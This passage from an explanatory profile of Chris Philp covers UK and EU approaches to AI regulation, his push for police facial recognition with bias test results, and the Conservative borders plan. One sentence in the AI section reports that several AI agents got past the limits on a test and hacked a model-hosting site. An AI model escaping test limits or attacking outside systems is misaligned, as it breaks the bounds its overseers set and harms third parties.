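The fairness principle in the British proposals would cover this. DCMS gave job applications as an example of a decision that should be "justifiable and not arbitrary". But Britain has no regulator for recruitment as a whole. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data and automated decisions, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination. Each would decide what fairness required and whether to issue guidance. Until they did, the company would have no new obligations.

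Existing law would still apply, so a rejected applicant could bring a discrimination claim, but she would first have to suspect that the software was the reason for her rejection. The Information Commissioner could fine the company for misusing personal data, but DCMS noted that the equality commission cannot fine anyone for breaking equality law.

The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 put software for screening job applications on a list of "high-risk" uses. The company would have to do a good deal of work before selling it:

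1. Identify the risks and reduce them.
2. Examine the training data for possible bias.
3. Write technical documentation, and design the software to keep records and allow human oversight.
4. Test its accuracy.
5. Assess whether it met the law's requirements, which the company could do itself without an outside inspector.
6. Register it in a public EU database.

It would then have to monitor the software in use and report serious incidents. The maximum fine was 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on training data, and 4% for most other breaches.

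The EU's method is more likely to catch the bias before anyone loses a job because of it. But every seller has to do the paperwork, including those whose software is fine, and small companies would find this hardest. The draft also gave the rejected applicant no right of her own to complain. The British method is cheaper and easier to change, but it relies heavily on somebody noticing the problem afterwards. If the company wanted to sell to employers in France, it would have to follow the EU procedure anyway.

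### What became of the approach

The white paper of 29 March 2023 changed the policy little. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the minister Paul Scully listed five principles instead of six, because the government had merged safety with security. Existing regulators would still apply them. In December 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that she expected no AI bill in that parliamentary session, according to a UK Parliament transcript. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* reports that the government's response to its consultation again rejected "unnecessary blanket rules".

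Rishi Sunak's government set up one major new body in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), to test the most advanced models. This went further than Philp, who had preferred to rely on existing bodies, although companies took part voluntarily.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful AI models. It has not passed such a law, even though the case for one has become stronger. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits on a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full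 range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

A few days later Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He did not propose a general law on AI, but said ministers were considering changes to a cyber security bill, for instance on reporting near misses.

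The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law on 6 December 2026. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, although the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm.

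Britain still has no general AI law, as Philp wanted, but ministers now defend this differently. Philp hoped that light rules would attract AI companies to Britain, whereas Reynolds fears that strict rules would lead foreign companies to withhold their products. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is close to what Philp told the Lords about social media in 2021. Whether Reynolds or Byrne is right depends on how much American developers value British customers. These developers already let the AI Security Institute test some models before release, but they may be less willing to accept a regulator with the power to block a launch.

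## What has he stood for on policing, surveillance and immigration since 2022?

Philp was policing minister, his longest ministerial job, from October 2022 until the Conservatives lost office in July 2024. As technology minister he had mostly talked about leaving companies free to develop AI, but at the Home Office he wanted the police to use it. He pushed facial recognition harder than any other policy.

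He also inherited a drive to recruit 20,000 extra police officers, which the government had promised in 2019. In April 2023 it announced that it had kept the promise, taking the total in England and Wales to a record of nearly 150,000, though Conservative-led governments had cut about 20,000 officers after 2010. Philp has since used officer numbers to criticise Labour. When the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, presented her police reforms in January 2026, he complained that there was "not one word" on total numbers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (2026). Central FM's *Facial recognition technology to be rolled out nationally* reports that he accused her of "presiding over falling total police numbers".

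Extra officers had not solved the problem of shoplifting. Police failed to identify a suspect in more than 54% of the cases reported in a year, according to Home Office figures in The Record, a cyber security news site. But shops often had footage of the thief, and Philp thought software could use it to identify them.

### What he asked the police to do

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In the first, live facial recognition, they load a watchlist of photographs into a system and point a camera at a street, usually from a van. The software scores how closely each passing face resembles those on the list. If a score is above a threshold, officers get an alert, compare the pictures and decide whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes faces that don't trigger an alert.

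In retrospective facial recognition, officers start with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and search a database for the same face. The main one is the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million police pictures of people in custody. Many of those people were never convicted of anything.

Philp wrote to chief constables about retrospective and live facial recognition in October 2023. In the Home Office's *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*, he encouraged routine retrospective searches for every type of crime and set a target of doubling them to more than 200,000 by May 2024. He supported live use at crowded places and events. He also mentioned £17.5m for a system to search all police image databases together, and AI tools that black out personal details in documents.

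He could not order any of this, because chief constables decide how to use their own officers. But searches did increase, and by December 2025 the police were making about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). That figure includes Scotland and some national agencies, so it doesn't compare exactly with his target. It is also hard to know how much of the increase he caused.

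### Passports and driving licences

At the Conservative conference in October 2023, Philp said he was asking police forces to run images through the passport database as well as custody pictures, for shoplifting and "for crime generally". Computer Weekly's *Policing minister wants to use UK passport data in facial recognition* reported that he hoped officers would be able to search everything at the press of a button within two years.

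Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, objected that people had handed over these photographs in order to travel or drive. He said the state would risk acting disproportionately and losing public trust if it ran every suspect's picture against all of them "simply because it can". Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, called the plan an "Orwellian nightmare". Philp's fellow Conservative David Davis, a former shadow Home Secretary, was among dozens of MPs and peers who warned that week about expanding facial recognition, according to the IET's *MPs call for urgent stop to police use of facial recognition tech*.

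It then emerged that some forces had been searching passport photographs since at least 2019. In *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, Wilding and Hymas counted 391 searches over five years, most of them in 2023.

Philp retreated somewhat from his conference speech. In March 2024 Philp (2024) told Privacy International and other campaigners that police could request passport searches only "on a limited basis", for the most serious investigations. He said going further would need "significant policy work" and probably a consultation.

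He was also inconsistent about police use of driving licence records. In December 2023 he told MPs that a clause in the Criminal Justice Bill would let police search the records using facial recognition. In January, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2024), he said the clause did not expressly authorise this and only let ministers make regulations later. Joanna Cherry, who chaired Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared the two statements in a letter to him and asked why neither the bill nor its supporting documents mentioned facial recognition (Cherry, *Criminal Justice Bill*, 2024).

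The statements are compatible, since the regulations could have allowed face searches. When Labour's Alex Norris pressed him on what the power was for, Philp agreed that such searches were "certainly a possibility that I have in mind". He suggested limiting them to serious crimes such as rape and murder, and said Parliament would debate the details. That limit is a reasonable safeguard, but it would have been better in the bill itself.

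The bill fell when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election. Labour then put the same powers into its own bill, according to Big Brother Watch's *Joint civil society briefing on Crime and Policing Bill* (2025).

### Croydon

Philp encouraged his local police commanders to try live facial recognition, and they did so in December 2023. He told MPs the following month that the system had produced 17 alerts, all accurate, and 17 arrests. Two weeks later, in a letter to the Labour MP Jess Phillips, he corrected the figures to 30 alerts, one of them false, and 15 arrests (Philp, 2024, *Criminal Justice Bill*).

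By November 2024 police were bringing facial recognition cameras to Croydon about once a week. Philp credited them with roughly 200 arrests in nine months, including that of a man wanted since 2017 for two rapes. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon* reported that when the Metropolitan Police, London's force, proposed fixed cameras, he called them "the logical next step".

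The fixed cameras ran as a pilot from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests. More than 470,000 people walked past them, with one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also reports a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the year before. The cameras may have contributed, but measuring their effect would require a comparison with similar places. The arrests are better evidence that the cameras helped, particularly the arrests of people the police had failed to find for years.

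Philp sometimes spoiled a good case by exaggerating it. In Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024), he said live facial recognition was 4,500 times less likely than stop and search to lead to an inappropriate stop. He was comparing the roughly 70% of searches that find nothing with the roughly 0.02% of passers-by who set off a false alert. Police don't stop most passers-by, so the second figure is bound to be tiny.

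A fairer comparison would include only the people the software picks out. In the first Croydon trial, half the alerts led to an arrest, about twice the 25–30% success rate Philp gave for stop and search. In the same debate, he said he thought the Court of Appeal had set a maximum false-alert rate of 1 in 1,000. Nine months earlier, he had told Phillips that the court had not set a specific level.

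### Accuracy and bias

Philp usually answered questions about racial bias in facial recognition software by saying that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, had tested it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) examined the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police used. The researchers sent volunteers through the crowds at five police deployments in 2022, then ran the video against large sets of photographs.

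At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 of the others. An older version had managed 72% and 1 in 1,000. To see whether mistakes fell unequally, Mansfield used a much larger list of 178,000 photographs:

| Threshold | Volunteers wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.62 | One |
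| 0.60 | Seven, with no statistically significant difference between groups |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More, with significantly more Black people than white or Asian people |

Philp quoted the finding for 0.6 accurately, but told MPs it meant there was no racial bias at that setting. Seven people are too few to show that, because a test on so few mistakes would detect only a very large imbalance. An imbalance did appear once there were more mistakes to count. Big Brother Watch (2023) read the report as confirming that the technology was biased and that police could choose settings to reduce this. Philp replied that police used the right settings and that officers always made the final decision. Both points are fair, although no statute then required forces to keep to 0.6.

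The larger problem was with retrospective searches. The Police National Database used different software, made by Cognitec, and the NPL did not report on it until October 2025. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers searched for people who were not in the database, so any result was a mistake. These are the error rates at a threshold of 0.8 (the two products' scales are not comparable):

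| Person in the picture | Searches that returned the wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A wrong result can lead the police to investigate somebody in the database who is not the person in the picture. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the mistakes, but the software then found only about 92% of the people who were in the database, compared with nearly all with no threshold.

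The Home Office accepted that some groups were more likely to appear wrongly in results "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that a trained operator and an investigator check each match, and that police need other evidence before acting. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, calls it "disappointing" that the regulator did not hear of the bias sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office.

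Philp deserves some credit, since the Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, while he was the minister. His letter to chief constables had also claimed NPL assurance only for the systems the Met and South Wales Police were using. But he asked forces to double their searches before anyone had the results for the software that most of those searches would use, and it would have been safer to wait. A replacement system that the Home Office describes as unbiased will be available to forces from 2027.

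### Was there enough law?

In March 2024 Philp assured the campaigners that a "comprehensive legal framework" already covered facial recognition. He meant police common law powers; human rights, equality and data protection law; and College of Policing guidance. The government had used the same phrase to reject a House of Lords committee's request for clearer rules, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects calls for clearer facial recognition laws*.

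The Labour MP Dawn Butler argued that live facial recognition makes people prove their innocence. Philp answered that an alert only gives officers a reason to check someone's identity, and that nobody is convicted because of one. He had told the committee in January that if the software was wrong, police would apologise and say "off you go".

Live facial recognition software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker in London, for his brother, who was on a watchlist. When Thompson declined to give his fingerprints, police threatened him with arrest, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He and Carlo took the Met to court.

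In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's policy on live facial recognition, finding the policy lawful (*Press Summary*, 2026). Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal would follow. The ruling supports Philp's view that police could use the technology under existing law, but it does not settle whether that law was good enough.

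By the November 2024 debate he had softened. He saw "some merit" in national rules, preferably regulations that ministers could update, but would not "go as far as Europe". If Britain had done so, he said, the rape suspects in Croydon would still be free. That is an overstatement, because the EU's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition to look for a rape suspect if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves. But the Act would probably not allow weekly scanning for 12,000 people wanted for all sorts of offences, which is how Croydon's police found the man wanted since 2017.

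Labour has kept live facial recognition. One of its ministers told the Commons that Philp was "a big fan of live facial recognition, as are we", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Grant Report Debate* (2026). In November 2026 the Home Office called the existing rules a "vast patchwork" and promised a specific law. Under it, police would have to believe that wanted people might be in an area before using live cameras there. Independent experts would have to test the software for bias, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

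William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed this but asked how the law would define proportionate use and whether the watchdog would have enough money (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). The government has yet to introduce the bill.

### Compelling the police

As shadow Home Secretary, Philp wants to make his 2023 request compulsory. In *Restore the Home Secretary's power to make police do basic work*, Philp (2026) proposed powers to make forces investigate properly, enforced by attaching conditions to funding or, as a last resort, removing a chief constable. Police would always have to run a suspect's picture through facial recognition, follow location signals from stolen goods and pursue stolen goods on sale online.

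He calculated that 36,800 more crimes a year would be solved if forces below average on facial recognition and tracking reached the average. This assumes the weaker forces lag only because they are not trying. Some may have fewer cameras or different kinds of crime, and identifying a suspect does not always solve the case. Even if he is right, the gain is less than 1% of the crimes police record.

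Jasleen Chaggar, of Big Brother Watch, accused the Conservatives of forgetting civil liberties. In *Let's take Chris Philp seriously*, an opinion newsletter, Hill (2026) agreed that victims deserve this much effort but doubted that police would find the time, as Philp implied, by no longer recording "non-crime hate incidents". Hill also expected chief constables to resist instructions on how to use stretched resources. The timing is a further difficulty, because forces would have to use the Cognitec system even more if the duty began before they had the new software.

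### The borders plan

The Conservatives would take Britain out of the European Convention on Human Rights and create a removals force modelled on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that finds and deports people without permission to stay. It would remove 150,000 people a year. In 2024 Britain recorded roughly 35,000 returns of all kinds, most of them voluntary.

The Convention is a 1950 treaty that British courts apply through the Human Rights Act. People facing removal use it mainly to argue that they would suffer torture or inhuman treatment abroad, or that they have a family life in Britain.

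Philp argues that judges have made immigration law unenforceable. In a June 2026 speech at the think tank Policy Exchange, he complained of "the tyranny of the courts", according to Dunn's New Statesman opinion sketch, *Chris Philp wants another go at fixing immigration* (2026). He also blames Labour for cancelling the Conservative scheme to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. In March 2026 he told the Commons that small-boat crossings had risen 45% since the election, according to Parallel Parliament's *274 Chris Philp debates involving the Home Office* (2026). He raised the case of a woman murdered by a man who arrived by boat in July 2024, and said the killer would have been among the first people eligible for removal to Rwanda.

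Leaving the Convention would remove some grounds for appeal, but probably fewer than Philp hopes. When the Supreme Court blocked the Rwanda scheme in 2023, it pointed out that other treaties and British statutes also forbid sending refugees into danger. The Conservatives then passed a law declaring Rwanda safe, but no deportation flight left before the election, so nobody knows whether the scheme would have deterred crossings. Hill quotes the Institute for Government as expecting the borders plan to face "significant challenge in the courts" too.

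Apart from any obstacle posed by judges, another country has to accept each person removed, and Britain leaving a European treaty does not oblige it to. Hill reports that the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, dismissed questions about where people would go as "irrelevant". Leaving could also harm policing, because Britain's trade agreement with the EU allows either side to end cooperation on criminal justice quickly if Britain leaves the Convention. That cooperation includes extradition and sharing DNA and fingerprint data, which a Home Secretary with Philp's views on catching criminals would presumably want to keep.

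Hill mainly objects to the ICE model. He fears that mass round-ups in London, where an estimated 400,000 unauthorised migrants live, would cause street battles and damage trust in the authorities. He would deport criminals but let some long-term residents earn legal status, an idea he credits to Boris Johnson. Hill also accuses Philp of falsely claiming in early 2025 that "foreign" people occupied 48% of London's social housing. The figure appears to come from census data on households headed by someone born abroad, many of whom are British citizens.

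Philp's critics also point out that he has had a turn at this already, as the minister for immigration compliance in 2020–21. Dunn contrasts the June speech with one from October 2019, when Philp said judges "cannot be subject to any form of political interference". (Dunn calls him an immigration minister at that point, but he was at the Ministry of Justice.)

In Philp's defence, a minister who tried to remove people under the existing law and couldn't has a reason to want different law, and Parliament can leave a treaty without interfering with any judge. But in that case his complaint is about the law that Parliament has kept in force, including while he was a minister, and "tyranny" is a strange word for judges applying it.
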